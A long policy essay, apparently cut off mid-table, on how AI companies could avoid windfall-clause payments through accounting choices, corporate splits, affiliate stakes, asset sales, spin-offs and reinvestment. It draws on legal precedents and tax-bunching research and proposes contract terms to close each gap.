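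A promise to apply accounting rules consistently offers limited protection, because a distributor that accepts a firm's existing methods could also be accepting their faults. When Westinghouse bought a nuclear construction business from Chicago Bridge & Iron in 2015, the contract required a price adjustment based on accounting principles applied consistently with past practice. Westinghouse claimed about $2 billion, largely because it thought the past practice had been wrong. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the adjustment was too narrow a process for that complaint.

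Audit rights would do more to catch invented costs than estimates chosen to reduce reported profit. An ordinary auditor checks whether the accounts are fair overall, and a common rule of thumb treats errors below about 5% of pre-tax profit as too small to matter. For a firm earning 2% of GWP, an error of 5% would be about $118 billion of profit, or $24 billion of the payment. The distributor would need its own auditor, with a much lower limit for acceptable errors and access to records of when the firm bought and retired its machines. Rajgopal wants companies to publish enough for investors to test their estimates, and suggests using prices and rents for used chips as an outside check, although the market for used AI chips is thin.

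A duty of good faith is a useful last resort. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American contract law already requires it, and the English-law analysis recommends writing it into the agreement. The duty could catch a firm whose emails showed that it had shortened the estimated lives of its servers to cheat the distributor. Qinetiq's success suggests that it would probably not catch a firm whose engineers had supplied a plausible reason. The contract could strengthen the duty by requiring the signatory, which has the evidence, to prove that any change in its estimates had a business purpose.

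Correcting payments later may work better than arguing about motives. If a server that the firm wrote off over three years is still running in its sixth, the parties can recalculate the earlier payments using its actual life and add interest. A firm that released an unused $50 billion provision would owe the $10 billion it had saved in the windfall year, even if its current profit was in the 1% bracket. Each year's profit would have to stay open to correction for much longer than the roughly two years needed for revisions to GWP, perhaps until the firm had retired the last machine it bought that year.

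The contract could also use the signatory's wish to impress investors to increase what the distributor receives. Any cost that the firm left out of its published adjusted profit would also be left out of the profit that determines its payment. The third-quarter figure for a firm with Anthropic's accounts would then be a profit of about $2.5 billion instead of a loss. The rule would exclude stock pay, which is a real cost to shareholders, and a firm could escape it by no longer publishing an adjusted figure. But the firm would then have to persuade investors that its official profit was misleadingly low without giving them a better number.

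## Moving profit to subsidiaries, affiliates and buyers

A signatory could also keep honest accounts but shift its profit to someone else. O'Keefe and colleagues address three ways to do this: assigning profit to a related company that has not signed, paying it out as dividends before the distributor collects, and selling the AI to an outside firm. Their answers work well when a signatory is already earning a windfall, but much less well if it transfers the valuable assets while outsiders still think they are worth little.

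### What a split is worth

A signatory that earns 2% of GWP owes 0.209% of GWP, or $247 billion at the 2025 level. If it splits into two signatories that earn 1% each, they owe a combined 0.018%, or $21 billion. The owners save $226 billion a year, even though both companies pay everything they owe. In the 2020 report's example, splitting the $5 trillion profit in half would cut the payment from $488 billion to about $45 billion.

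| How a profit of 2% of GWP is divided | Total payment (% of GWP) | Total payment in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 0.209 | $247 billion |
| 1.5% and 0.5% | 0.113 | $134 billion |
| 1% and 1% | 0.018 | $21 billion |
| Three equal companies | 0.017 | $20 billion |
| Twenty equal companies | 0 | 0 |

The first split of the profit produces nearly all of the reduction in the payment. Even an unequal split is effective, since moving a quarter of the profit to a second company reduces the payment by almost half.

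Separation can reduce profit, because the two companies may have to duplicate research or stop sharing data. But the owners would still be better off if an equal split destroyed up to 9.6% of the combined profit. A firm would probably stay together if its parts depended heavily on each other, but it might split if it had grown by buying unrelated businesses.

### Consolidated accounts

Splitting profit between two companies does not reduce what a signatory owes if both companies still belong to it. A parent's consolidated accounts combine the income and costs of the parent and every company it controls, and leave out transactions between them. Microsoft's annual report, for example, uses this method. If a parent charges its subsidiary $300 billion for the use of a model, the parent's income rises by $300 billion, the subsidiary's falls by the same amount, and the group's profit does not change.

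O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on this rule, but they would also write it into the contract. They suggest that the clause bind the parent company and define its profit as the sum of its own profit and that of all its subsidiaries. Consolidated profit would be a better measure, because it counts money passed between the companies only once. If a subsidiary earned $100 billion and paid it all to the parent as a dividend, adding the two companies' separate profits would count that money as $200 billion.

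A firm can control a company without holding a majority of its votes. After the collapse of Enron, which had kept debts in companies outside its accounts, American rule-makers required firms to consolidate some companies they control by contract. Roughly, a firm must do so if it directs the company's most important activities and bears a significant part of its gains or losses. A signatory therefore could not easily escape the clause by having a friendly trust hold the shares of a company it ran.

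### Parents, siblings and new companies

Consolidation adds the profit of the signatory's subsidiaries to its own, but not the profit of its parent or of the parent's other subsidiaries, so it matters a great deal which company signs.

Google reorganized in this way in 2015, for reasons unrelated to any windfall clause. It created Alphabet as a new parent company and moved several of its ventures out from under Google, making them its sister companies. Delaware law let it do so without a shareholder vote. If Google had signed a clause in 2014 that covered only itself and its subsidiaries, the clause would have stopped covering those ventures' profits when they moved.

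The contract could bar the signatory's board from approving a new parent company unless that parent also signs. It could also require guarantees from related companies. O'Keefe and colleagues note that lenders routinely use a parent's guarantee of its subsidiary's debts, but that guarantees by a subsidiary for its parent, or by one sister company for another, are harder to enforce because the guarantor does not control the debtor.

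A signatory might instead move the debt and leave the profitable business where it is. Texas law allows a company to divide into two and choose which of them takes each asset and liability. Johnson & Johnson did this in 2021 with the claims of people who blamed its talcum powder for their cancers, moving them to a new subsidiary that then filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court threw out the bankruptcy in 2023 because the subsidiary could call on Johnson & Johnson for money and so was not in financial distress. A windfall clause should forbid such divisions, since a better-planned one might succeed.

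A company's promise also doesn't bind the people who work there. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, and a clause signed by OpenAI in 2020 would not have bound the new company. They didn't leave to avoid a donation, but founders who wanted to escape a clause could resign, raise new money from the same investors and rebuild the system. Founders could personally promise that any AI company they start or control will sign. Ordinary researchers are unlikely to accept such a condition, and California, where many AI firms are based, generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements.

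### Stakes without control

A firm can collect a large part of another company's profit without controlling it. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, a Polish news report on Microsoft's 2026 accounts, values the stake at $135 billion. Microsoft uses the equity method instead of consolidating OpenAI. Under this method, an investor with influence but not control records its share of the other company's profit or loss.

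Microsoft reports that share under "other income (expense)", below its operating income, according to the filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. The OpenAI investments cost Microsoft $3.09 billion in the quarter to September 2025, and the article estimated OpenAI's total loss at about $11.5 billion by treating that cost as a 27% share. A year later, the investments produced a gain of $207 million, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

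Microsoft's reported gain or loss on OpenAI does not always reflect how OpenAI's business is doing. According to bubbles.town's summary of a Microsoft filing, Microsoft had a net gain of $5.9 billion on OpenAI in the nine months to March 2026, mostly from dilution. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with a smaller share of a company with more assets, and it recorded the increase in the value of its share of those assets as income. Microsoft (2026) excludes the effects of its OpenAI investments from the adjusted profit it shows investors.

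Microsoft's sales to OpenAI are ordinary revenue, so any profit on them counts under every definition of profit a clause is likely to use. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts these sales at $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

Suppose Microsoft had signed a windfall clause but OpenAI had not, and OpenAI made a profit equal to 1% of GWP. The table adds different fractions of that profit to Microsoft's operating income of $155.2 billion for the year to June 2026. It excludes OpenAI's taxes and Microsoft's other investments.

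| How the clause treats OpenAI | Profit counted | Microsoft's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out, as operating income does | $155 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Counts Microsoft's 27% share | $475 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Counts all of it, as if Microsoft controlled OpenAI | $1,339 billion | $42 billion |

The fairest option is to count only Microsoft's 27% share of OpenAI's profit, since the rest belongs to OpenAI's other owners. A clause based on operating income should therefore add the signatory's share of profit from companies it partly owns, whether or not they pay dividends. If OpenAI had also signed, Microsoft would need a credit for its share of what OpenAI had already paid.

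The amount a signatory owes can also jump when it gains or loses control of an affiliate. Suppose a signatory earns 1.2% of GWP from its own business and owns 51% of an affiliate that earns 1%. Consolidated pre-tax profit normally includes all of a controlled company's profit, even the part that belongs to outside shareholders, so the signatory's profit is counted as 2.2% of GWP and it owes $295 billion. If it reduces its stake to 49% and gives up control, only its share of the affiliate's profit counts and it owes $174 billion. Counting only that share in both cases would shrink the gap to under $5 billion. The clause would then miss the outside shareholders' 49% or 51% of the affiliate's profit unless the affiliate had also signed, which is a reason to ask large joint ventures to sign.

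### Dividends and buybacks

Paying a dividend doesn't reduce what a signatory owes, because the formula uses reported profit, which dividends don't change. But it may leave the signatory without enough money when the payment falls due.

The rule that dividends must come from surplus is meant to prevent this. In Delaware, surplus is roughly a company's assets minus its debts and its stated capital, which is usually a small amount set when it issued its shares. A signatory with $3 trillion of assets, $1 trillion of other debts and $10 billion of stated capital would have a surplus of $1.99 trillion. A windfall debt of $247 billion would cut that to $1.743 trillion. The company could lawfully pay out the whole surplus and still have enough left to pay the distributor. Directors who knowingly or carelessly pay out more are personally liable.

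The rule has gaps. Delaware companies may pay a "nimble" dividend out of recent profits even if they have no surplus, and O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that the contract require the signatory to pay the distributor first. Delaware courts also let directors use the current value of assets instead of the figure in the accounts, and the current value of an AI system is largely a matter of opinion. A larger gap is that the rule protects only existing debts. Two years before a windfall, the company's possible future payments would be valued at very little, so it could distribute nearly everything it has.

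A quarterly reserve would help more than a lawsuit after the money has left. The signatory would put its estimated payment for the year into a separate account before paying dividends or buying back its own shares. Buybacks matter as much as dividends because both send cash to shareholders. Microsoft spent $22.3 billion on buybacks and $26.4 billion on dividends in its last financial year.

### Selling the AI at full price

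The third route is to sell the AI to a firm that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price counts as the signatory's profit, so the clause applies to it. They imagine assets worth X trillion dollars, of which shareholders would keep a third and the distributor would receive two-thirds. A board that sold for less than X would fail in its duty to shareholders, who would be better off keeping the assets. If the sale price is X or more, the distributor receives at least as much as it would have without a sale.

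The argument works for any single rate, although two-thirds is above the 50% top rate in their own schedule. A seller that owes a fifth of its profit, for example, keeps four-fifths of the price if it sells and four-fifths of the earnings if it doesn't.

The 2020 schedule has several rates, however, and a sale puts many years of profit into a single year. If an AI business earns 2% of GWP every year and future profit is discounted at 10% a year, the business is worth 20% of GWP, or $23.7 trillion. The table assumes that the whole sale price is profit, that the seller has no other income, and that GWP stays at its 2025 level.

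| Choice | Value to the distributor | Value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the business | $2.5 trillion | $21.2 trillion |
| Sell it for $23.7 trillion | $8.1 trillion | $15.6 trillion |
| Sell it for $34.8 trillion | $13.6 trillion | $21.2 trillion |

The sale more than triples the value of what the distributor receives, because half of the price falls in the 50% bracket. Shareholders would have to sell the business for 47% more than its value to do as well as by keeping it. The designers' case is therefore stronger than they claim when the sale is open and the price is fair.

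*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student who set the project aside in 2023, objects that some buyers might pay such a premium. A national government, for instance, may care more about distant profits than a company does. In the example above, a buyer that discounted the future at less than 6.8% a year would value the business at more than $34.8 trillion. That is more than a year's output of the United States, so the buyer might struggle to raise the money. The objection shows that a sale is possible, but not that it would hurt the distributor, which would receive over five times as much as it would have otherwise.

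When a company sells a major line of business, American accounting rules require it to report the gain separately as a "discontinued operation", after the line for income before taxes. A clause that defined profit only as income before taxes would therefore miss the gain on the sale that its designers have in mind. The contract should add discontinued operations back to profit.

### Leaving before the windfall

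The sale argument depends on the price reflecting what the assets will earn. The remedies essay describes a way around this. A majority shareholder believes that one unit of the signatory has an 80% chance of triggering the clause soon, and few others know it. The shareholder has the signatory sell the unit to a company that has not signed, in exchange for shares in that company. The signatory then distributes those shares to its own shareholders.

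Suppose outsiders value the unit at $400 billion. The signatory records at most that much profit and owes a one-time payment of about $2.8 billion. If the unit later earns 2% of GWP, the distributor goes without $247 billion a year.

The essay doesn't mention that the second company's existing owners would share in the windfall. If that company was also worth $400 billion, they would hold half of the combined company and collect half of the windfall, whereas the clause would have taken only about 10%. For the signatory's shareholders to gain, the other owners could hold no more than about a tenth of the combined company, so the second company could be worth no more than about $47 billion before the deal. A company that small buying a unit more than eight times its size would attract attention, but the deal might not prove bad faith.

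A spin-off avoids the problem because there is no buyer. The signatory puts the unit into a new company and gives that company's shares to its existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so they own the same businesses as before. American accounting rules generally treat such a spin-off as a transfer at book value, so it produces no profit and no payment.

International accounting rules usually require the company to value the unit at its market price and record the difference from book value as profit, unless the same party controls the unit before and after the spin-off. Under those rules, a signatory that spun off a unit worth $5 trillion with a negligible book value would owe about $774 billion, but would have received no cash from the spin-off to pay it. An early spin-off would still cost little or nothing under either set of rules.

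Companies often have good reasons to split up. eBay spun off PayPal in 2015 after pressure from an investor, and by 2021 PayPal was worth several times as much as eBay. If eBay had signed a windfall clause, a rule against separations intended to avoid payment would not have applied, even though the more valuable business had left the company.

A better rule would make the new company sign the clause as a condition of the separation. For perhaps ten years, the parties would add up the separated companies' profits, apply the brackets to the total, and divide the bill in proportion to profit. Two halves of a firm earning 2% of GWP would together owe $247 billion. The rule could also apply if a court broke up the signatory. When the Supreme Court dissolved Standard Oil in 1911, its shareholders received shares in each of the successor companies, so the break-up did not at first spread the wealth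 more widely. After ten years of share trading and competition, the case for treating the companies as one would be weaker.

Similarly, bond contracts often forbid a borrower to transfer "all or substantially all" of its assets unless the buyer takes over the debt. In *Sharon Steel* (1982), a company sold itself in pieces and the last buyer tried to take over its low-interest debt, but a federal appeals court held that the last piece was not substantially all of the company. That phrase would protect a distributor poorly, because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may be a tiny part of a signatory's recorded assets and still generate most of its future profit. The clause should name model weights, patents and research units.

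Licences need the same treatment, because a signatory can license a copy of its model to an unsigned affiliate and keep using the original. If the affiliate pays $1 billion a year for a licence that earns it $500 billion, only the $1 billion reaches the signatory's accounts. The contract could require a fair price for any licence to a company with overlapping owners, although a fair price for a unique model may be impossible to determine.

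### What tax authorities have learned

Tax authorities have argued about fair prices for decades, because multinational companies can lower their taxes by moving profit between their subsidiaries. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted more than $600 billion to tax havens in 2015, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argue that the usual data include some income twice and that the true amount is much smaller, at least for American companies.

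If a clause allowed profit shifting, even a moderate amount would greatly reduce payments. If a signatory earning 2% of GWP moved 36% of its profit beyond the clause's reach, its payment would fall by 69%, from $247 billion to $77 billion, because most of the shifted profit would come out of the 20% bracket.

The clause largely avoids this problem because it uses worldwide profit. Microsoft attributes its lower tax rate mainly to foreign earnings from an operations centre in Ireland. Moving profit from the United States to Ireland changes Microsoft's tax bill but not its consolidated profit before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the same point with a US rule that left foreign profits untaxed until a company brought them home. Congress largely ended that rule in 2017, but a contract can still cover profits wherever a company earns them.

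Prices between related companies matter again when one of them is outside the group. Disputes over these prices can last many years. Microsoft disclosed in 2023 that the US tax authority wanted another $28.9 billion for 2004 to 2013, mostly over the prices its companies had charged each other. Microsoft's auditor still listed unresolved pricing questions among the hardest parts of the 2026 accounts. A distributor would have the same kind of dispute, with fewer powers and less staff than a tax authority.

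Governments have tried to define a corporate group precisely in two OECD projects. One of them, Pillar Two, is a 15% minimum tax on groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. It defines a group roughly as an ultimate parent and every company in its consolidated accounts. The rules also cover parents that do not publish such accounts, and subsidiaries left out only because they are small or up for sale. Two parents count as a single group if investors must buy and sell their shares together. Joint ventures are covered if the parent owns at least half, so Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would be too small.

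Pillar Two is in force in dozens of countries, including Britain, Japan and most of the European Union. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt US-based groups from its main cross-border charges, though other countries can still apply their own minimum taxes to those groups' local profits.

Most of these definitions would suit a windfall clause, but the treatment of break-ups would not. After a break-up, Pillar Two tests each new group separately against the revenue threshold. This works with a threshold of €750 million, because the pieces of a giant company are all far above it, but the windfall threshold is so high that a single split can bring both halves down to it.

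Pillar One comes closer to what a windfall clause needs. It would let the countries where customers live tax part of the profit of groups with revenue above €20 billion and margins above 10%. The draft treaty, which the OECD published in 2023, includes a rule against fragmentation, aimed at owners such as investment funds that divide a group mainly to get each part under the revenue threshold. The treaty cannot take effect without the United States, which rejected the OECD's tax deal in January 2025. Drafters of a windfall clause can therefore copy the rule's wording, but they have no evidence on whether it works.

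### Damages and good-faith buyers

A contract can forbid all these manoeuvres, but if the signatory breaks it, the distributor still needs a court to grant a useful remedy. The remedies essay, a companion to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, argues that English courts often could not. Their usual remedy is damages, which put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The loss must be one that both parties could have seen as "not unlikely" when they signed. If the loss depends on a hypothetical future, the judge estimates the chances but awards nothing for "remote speculation".

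Suppose a signatory wrongly transfers a model that might produce payments of $247 billion a year, starting in ten years. At a 10% discount rate, those payments would be worth about $1 trillion today if they were certain. A judge who put the chance at 20% would award about $210 billion, and one who put it at 1% would award $10 billion. A judge who dismissed the payments as speculation would award nothing. According to the essay, judges will probably remain sceptical until the windfall arrives.

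This problem mostly concerns breaches before the windfall. Once a signatory has reported the profit, the formula determines how much it owes, and the essay accepts that overdue payments raise no question of remoteness. A slow lawsuit could help the distributor, because English courts sometimes assess damages at a date after the breach, when the judge might know how much the model had earned.

The essay also warns of efficient breach, in which breaking a contract and paying damages costs less than keeping it. A firm that owes $247 billion and has a 90% chance of losing in court saves about $25 billion on average by refusing to pay, before legal fees and damage to its reputation. To remove the incentive, the court would have to award at least 11% more than the debt. If the firm had an even chance of winning, the award would have to be at least double the debt.

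Contracts normally can't provide for this, since English and American courts refuse to enforce penalties that go well beyond the injured party's legitimate interest. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) describes an exception in Delaware, where a new law allows penalty clauses in merger agreements. That exception doesn't cover windfall clauses, but Delaware could pass a similar one for them. Until then, setting a higher payment with a discount for paying promptly might have much the same effect, although a judge could see it as a disguised penalty.

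The distributor might prefer an order for specific performance, which compels the signatory to do what it promised. English courts rarely grant one if money would be enough, and they refuse if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise. American law starts from a similar position, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020). The essay therefore recommends that the distributor take on real duties and that the contract name specific performance as the main remedy, though it says English courts probably would not follow such a term. Aggarwal and colleagues find Delaware courts more willing to follow one, at least in mergers, which is an argument for choosing Delaware law.

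Two of the essay's other suggestions are less promising. One is a term stating that both parties consider a windfall realistic, so that the signatory cannot later call it speculation. Even according to the essay, a court would probably strike this out as a penalty. The other is a panel of experts to set the damages, but the signatory would push for sceptics and would always know more than the panel about its own models.

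The most serious risk in the essay is a sale to a buyer who acts in good faith, because English courts will not normally order a signatory to break that contract. They do act against shams. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man who had agreed to sell land transferred it to a company he owned to avoid the sale, and the judge ordered both to complete it. But a genuine buyer could keep the AI and leave the distributor with a claim for damages. English law on transfers meant to defeat creditors is similarly limited, because the distributor must show that the buyer paid significantly too little, which is hard when nobody agrees what the model is worth.

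A public windfall clause would give the distributor protection that a secret one would not, because a buyer would find it harder to claim good faith. A buyer who knowingly helps to break a contract can be liable for the loss. Texaco bought Getty Oil after Getty had already agreed to a deal with Pennzoil, and in 1985 a Texas jury awarded Pennzoil $10.5 billion. Texaco went bankrupt and eventually settled for $3 billion.

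A registered security interest over the signatory's models and patents, similar to a mortgage, would give the distributor even stronger protection. A buyer would usually take the assets subject to the distributor's claim, even if it didn't know about it. Ordinary customers with non-exclusive licences would be unaffected. The signatory's lenders would object to another creditor having a claim on its best assets, and a firm that needed to borrow heavily might refuse to sign on these terms.

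### A debtor richer than most states

A signatory with profits of 2% of GWP would make $2.4 trillion a year, more than the yearly revenue of all but a few governments. Besides the safeguards on legal fees and AI access, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach and a record of effective enforcement, and giving the distributor an ownership stake in the firm. In their shorter 2019 paper, they say that most of the problems left after careful drafting would come from firms deliberately ignoring their obligations, which the clause probably cannot solve alone.

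Winning a case against a powerful debtor can be much easier than collecting the money. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia lost its last challenge in the Dutch courts in 2025, when most of the award was still unpaid.

It is easier to collect a debt from a company than from a state, because a company has no sovereign immunity and needs banks, suppliers and customers in many countries. An arbitration clause would let the distributor take an award to courts in more than 170 countries that have agreed to enforce such awards. But the assets those courts could seize may be small compared with the debt. Microsoft's foreign companies hold about $175 billion of its buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets, and its American ones hold $300 billion. If a firm with similar holdings owed $247 billion for one year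 and the US government took its side, seizing all of its long-lived assets abroad would not cover that year's payment.

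## Avoiding the trigger through pricing and reinvestment

A signatory can keep all its assets, report its profit honestly and still owe very little by keeping its profit low. It can hire researchers, raise salaries, build data centers or cut prices. All of this is legal, and a well-run company might do most of it anyway.

### When spending beats profit

In the 20% bracket, owners keep 80 cents of each extra dollar of profit, before income tax, so they gain from spending a dollar on anything worth more than 80 cents to them. In the 50% bracket, it only has to be worth more than 50 cents. Income tax makes wasteful spending even more tempting. Under current American tax rules, owners keep about 63 cents of an extra dollar just above the windfall threshold and 31 cents in the top bracket.

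These figures apply to benefits that never appear as profit, such as a private jet or political influence. If the spending later increases profit, the firm owes a share of that profit under the clause too. The table shows how much a dollar of spending must produce, in today's money, for the owners to break even. It assumes the firm can deduct the dollar immediately and leaves out income tax.

| What the dollar produces | Spent in the 20% bracket | Spent in the 50% bracket |
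|---|---|---|
| A benefit that never counts as profit | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| Later profit in the 1% bracket | $0.81 | $0.51 |
| Later profit in the 20% bracket | $1.00 | $0.63 |
| Later profit in the 50% bracket | $1.60 | $1.00 |

A firm that expects to stay in the same bracket has no reason to invest in a project that returns less than it costs. Such a project becomes attractive if the firm expects to drop to a lower bracket, or if the people in charge want something other than profit.

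### $100 billion spent two ways

The effect on the payment also depends on what the firm spends money on. Suppose a signatory is heading for a profit of 2% of GWP, or $2.37 trillion, and decides at the start of the year to spend another $100 billion. Spending on pay and research normally counts as a cost at once, while spending on a data center counts only as the data center depreciates.

| | Research and pay | AI servers with a five-year life |
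|---|---|---|
| Fall in this year's profit | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Fall in this year's payment | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Fall in payments over five years | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Value of that saving today, at a 10% discount rate | $20 billion | $16.7 billion |

A real data center would save less, because buildings last longer than servers and land does not depreciate at all.

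If the firm spent the whole $2.37 trillion on research and pay, it would report no profit and owe nothing. If it spent the money on servers instead, it would still report a profit of $1.89 trillion and owe about $153 billion, with none of the year's cash left to pay it. Even if it bought the same amount every year, depreciation would not equal its spending until the fifth year.

O'Keefe and colleagues give unnecessary capital spending as an example of how a firm might hold its profit down. Under their definition of profit, that is one of the slower ways to do it, and hiring more researchers than the firm needs would work much faster.

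### Companies that reinvest without a clause

Amazon shows how long a company can grow without earning much. Its sales rose from $610 million in 1998 to $89 billion in 2014, when it lost $241 million and spent $9.3 billion on what its accounts call technology and content. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, had told shareholders in 1997 that the company would put long-term market leadership ahead of short-term profit. Amazon's pre-tax profit first reached 0.01% of GWP in 2018. If it had signed a windfall clause at its founding, it would have owed nothing in any year through 2024, when it earned about $69 billion before tax.

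Amazon, which had no windfall clause, kept prices low and spent heavily because it expected to earn more later. Investors shared that expectation and valued the company at over $140 billion at the end of a year in which it lost money.

The AI building boom involves much larger sums. Amazon spent about $130 billion on property and equipment in 2025. But companies deduct the cost of data centers from their profits gradually, so those building them still report very large profits. If Alphabet had deducted the full cost of its buildings and equipment when it bought them, its 2025 profit before tax would have been $88.5 billion instead of $158.8 billion, and it would have owed nothing under the 2020 schedule.

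This history makes avoidance very hard to prove. A distributor that accused a signatory of spending too much would have to explain why similar spending was good business at Amazon. The signatory would have internal forecasts showing that each project might pay off, and some of them would have been made in good faith. As in the Cyveillance earnout case, a court would probably want evidence of intent.

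### Prudent or unnecessary

O'Keefe and colleagues do not want to discourage all of this spending. In an endnote to their definition of profit, they expect further discussion of accounting methods, especially so that firms can reinvest prudently without being penalized. They also point out that a firm this large would produce a significant part of the world's output, so a sharp cut in its investment could slow growth for everyone. They do not say how to tell prudent investment from unnecessary investment.

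The most generous rule would let a signatory deduct capital spending immediately. If the firm earning 2% of GWP spent half of that on servers, it would owe $10.7 billion that year, compared with about $200 billion under five-year depreciation. The advantage is that a firm that stays in the 20% bracket would still build every data center that would have been worth building without the clause. But a firm that kept expanding could postpone payment indefinitely.

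A compromise would allow the immediate deduction but record the postponed payment as a debt to the distributor. The debt would fall due when the firm slowed its investment, paid dividends or bought back shares. It would carry interest so that the delay didn't reduce the value of the payment.

Special treatment for "prudent" spending would be a worse solution, because firms would relabel their costs to qualify. *Tax Avoidance Through Corporate Accounting* (Love, 2025) studies a Texas tax reform that favoured workers' pay and the cost of goods sold over other expenses. The difference was worth only 1% of the amount spent. Companies made no discernible change in what they bought, but moved enough costs into the "goods sold" category to shrink the tax base by 4%. In the 20% bracket, relabelling a cost could be worth 20 times as much.

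### Who gains from low prices

A price cut also lowers profit at once, but the money goes to customers. Suppose a firm in the 20% bracket cuts its prices by a total of $100 billion and sells the same amount as before. Customers gain $100 billion, the owners lose $80 billion and the distributor loses $20 billion. In practice, the lower price would also attract some new customers, a benefit the clause cannot provide.

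The clause does not by itself give a firm a reason to charge less, because in any one bracket the most profitable price also leaves the owners with the most after the payment. A firm that charges less than that must have another goal, such as gaining users, winning public goodwill or driving out a rival. The clause makes those goals cheaper to pursue, because a fifth of the forgone profit would have gone to the distributor.

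Whether the public gains from the exchange depends on who the customers are. Leaving the owners' loss aside, the $100 billion discount does more good than the distributor would have done with the lost $20 billion, unless the distributor can do over five times as much good with each dollar. The distributor seems likely to do that much good if the customers are mostly banks and software companies and it would have paid for malaria prevention in poor countries. This is less likely if the discount goes straight to poor people, for example through cheap medical advice. People who have lost their jobs may gain little from a discount in either case, since they can't afford to buy much.

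Broad price cuts mostly help to limit concentrated wealth, because they take four times as much from the owners as from the distributor. The exception is a firm that sells cheaply to drive out its rivals and then raises its prices. The distributor would collect a share of the later profit, but customers could lose more from the higher prices than they had saved. Competition authorities, unlike a distributor, have the powers to investigate this. A windfall clause should probably leave broad price cuts alone.

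### Favours to owners and managers

Cheap sales to the owners' other companies, however, can make the owners better off. Suppose the same people own a signatory and a robotics company in the same proportions, and the signatory gives the robotics company $10 billion of AI services. Without a clause, the owners gain nothing, because one company's loss is the other's gain. With a clause, if the signatory is in the 20% bracket, the owners gain $2 billion because the signatory pays the distributor that much less.

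If the two companies have different owners, the favour can be worth far more to one owner than to the others. A founder who holds 10% of the signatory and all of the robotics company would gain $10 billion through the robotics company and lose $800 million through the signatory. The signatory's other shareholders would lose $7.2 billion. The founder would want this deal even without a clause, when the founder's loss would be $1 billion, so the main protection is company law and shareholders willing to sue. That protection may be weak if the founder controls both companies and the other shareholders are passive.

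A fair-price rule like the one for licences could cover both cases by calculating profit as if related buyers had paid what unrelated customers pay. A discount open to everyone would still reduce the calculated profit in full. American listed companies must already disclose most dealings worth more than $120,000 with their directors, executives and largest shareholders, so the distributor could start with those disclosures. As with licences, the rule would not work for a service that the signatory sells only to related buyers.

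Perks for managers are harder to catch because each may have a business purpose. In the 20% bracket, a $100 million estate for executive retreats costs shareholders only $80 million once the firm has written it off. A manager who enjoys the estate and owns few shares bears almost none of that cost. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* focuses on managers' control over donations, but managers also control spending inside the firm, where no distributor has a say. Extending the cap on each person's stock pay to cover salary and perks would stop the worst cases, but a chief executive could still spend $50 billion on a favourite project that the company could plausibly describe as research.

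### How companies respond to tax thresholds

Taxes offer some evidence of how strongly firms react when the rate on extra profit jumps. If companies hold their profit down to avoid a higher rate, an unusual number of them should report profits close to the threshold where that rate starts, a pattern economists call bunching. Economists estimate how many companies would be there without the threshold, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers further away, and treat the excess as a response to the tax. From that excess they calculate an elasticity, the percentage rise in reported profit for each 1% rise in the share of an extra dollar that the company keeps.

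*The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income* (Devereux, Liu and Loretz, 2013) uses British company tax returns from 2001 to 2008, about a million a year. In 2002 the marginal tax rate rose from 19% to 32.75% once profit passed £300,000. Companies clustered sharply around that threshold, mostly just below it, as if leaving room for error. The estimated elasticity of taxable income was between 0.13 and 0.17 there, and between 0.53 and 0.56 at a second threshold of £10,000, below which the tax rate was zero for several years. The government abolished the £10,000 threshold in 2006, and by 2007 the extra clustering there had disappeared, which is good evidence that the tax had caused it.

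Some of these companies avoided the higher rate by investing. In a preliminary draft of *The Investment Effect of Taxation*, Brockmeyer (2013) finds unusually high investment among companies at the £10,000 threshold, especially in equipment that they could write off quickly. Companies that would not otherwise have invested account for 8% to 19% of the bunching, and companies that invested more than usual account for another 4% to 17%. Bunching was stronger among growing companies and weaker where cheating was easier, so she concludes that most of the investment was real. This is close to the unnecessary capital spending that O'Keefe and colleagues worry about, though on a tiny scale.

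American estimates are higher. Coles, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?*, find an elasticity of 0.91 among private companies. They compare companies that reach the same tax bracket at different levels of income because their past losses differ slightly. About two-thirds of the response came from timing and accounting, and a third from changes in the business itself. Large companies responded a little less than small ones. The paper also cites Jonathan Gruber and Joshua Rauh's earlier estimate of 0.20 for public companies.

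The largest response comes from a notch in Costa Rica's tax schedule, where a small increase in a company's revenue can raise the tax rate on all of its profit. Bachas and Soto (2021), in *Corporate Taxation under Weak Enforcement*, find that companies facing the higher rate reported slightly less revenue and much higher costs, which gives a profit elasticity of 3 to 5. Weak enforcement probably explains part of this, since companies can invent costs if nobody checks them.

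#### From 1% to 20%

At the windfall threshold, the amount a signatory keeps from an extra dollar of profit falls 19%, from 99 cents to 80. That is slightly more than the 17% fall at Britain's £300,000 threshold. The table applies the published elasticities to a firm that would report a profit of 2% of GWP if the rate stayed at 1%. At the higher rate, its reported profit is 2% × (80/99)^elasticity of GWP.

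| Companies studied | Elasticity | Reported profit (% of GWP) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0 | 2.00 | $247 billion |
| British, near £300,000 | 0.15 | 1.94 | $232 billion |
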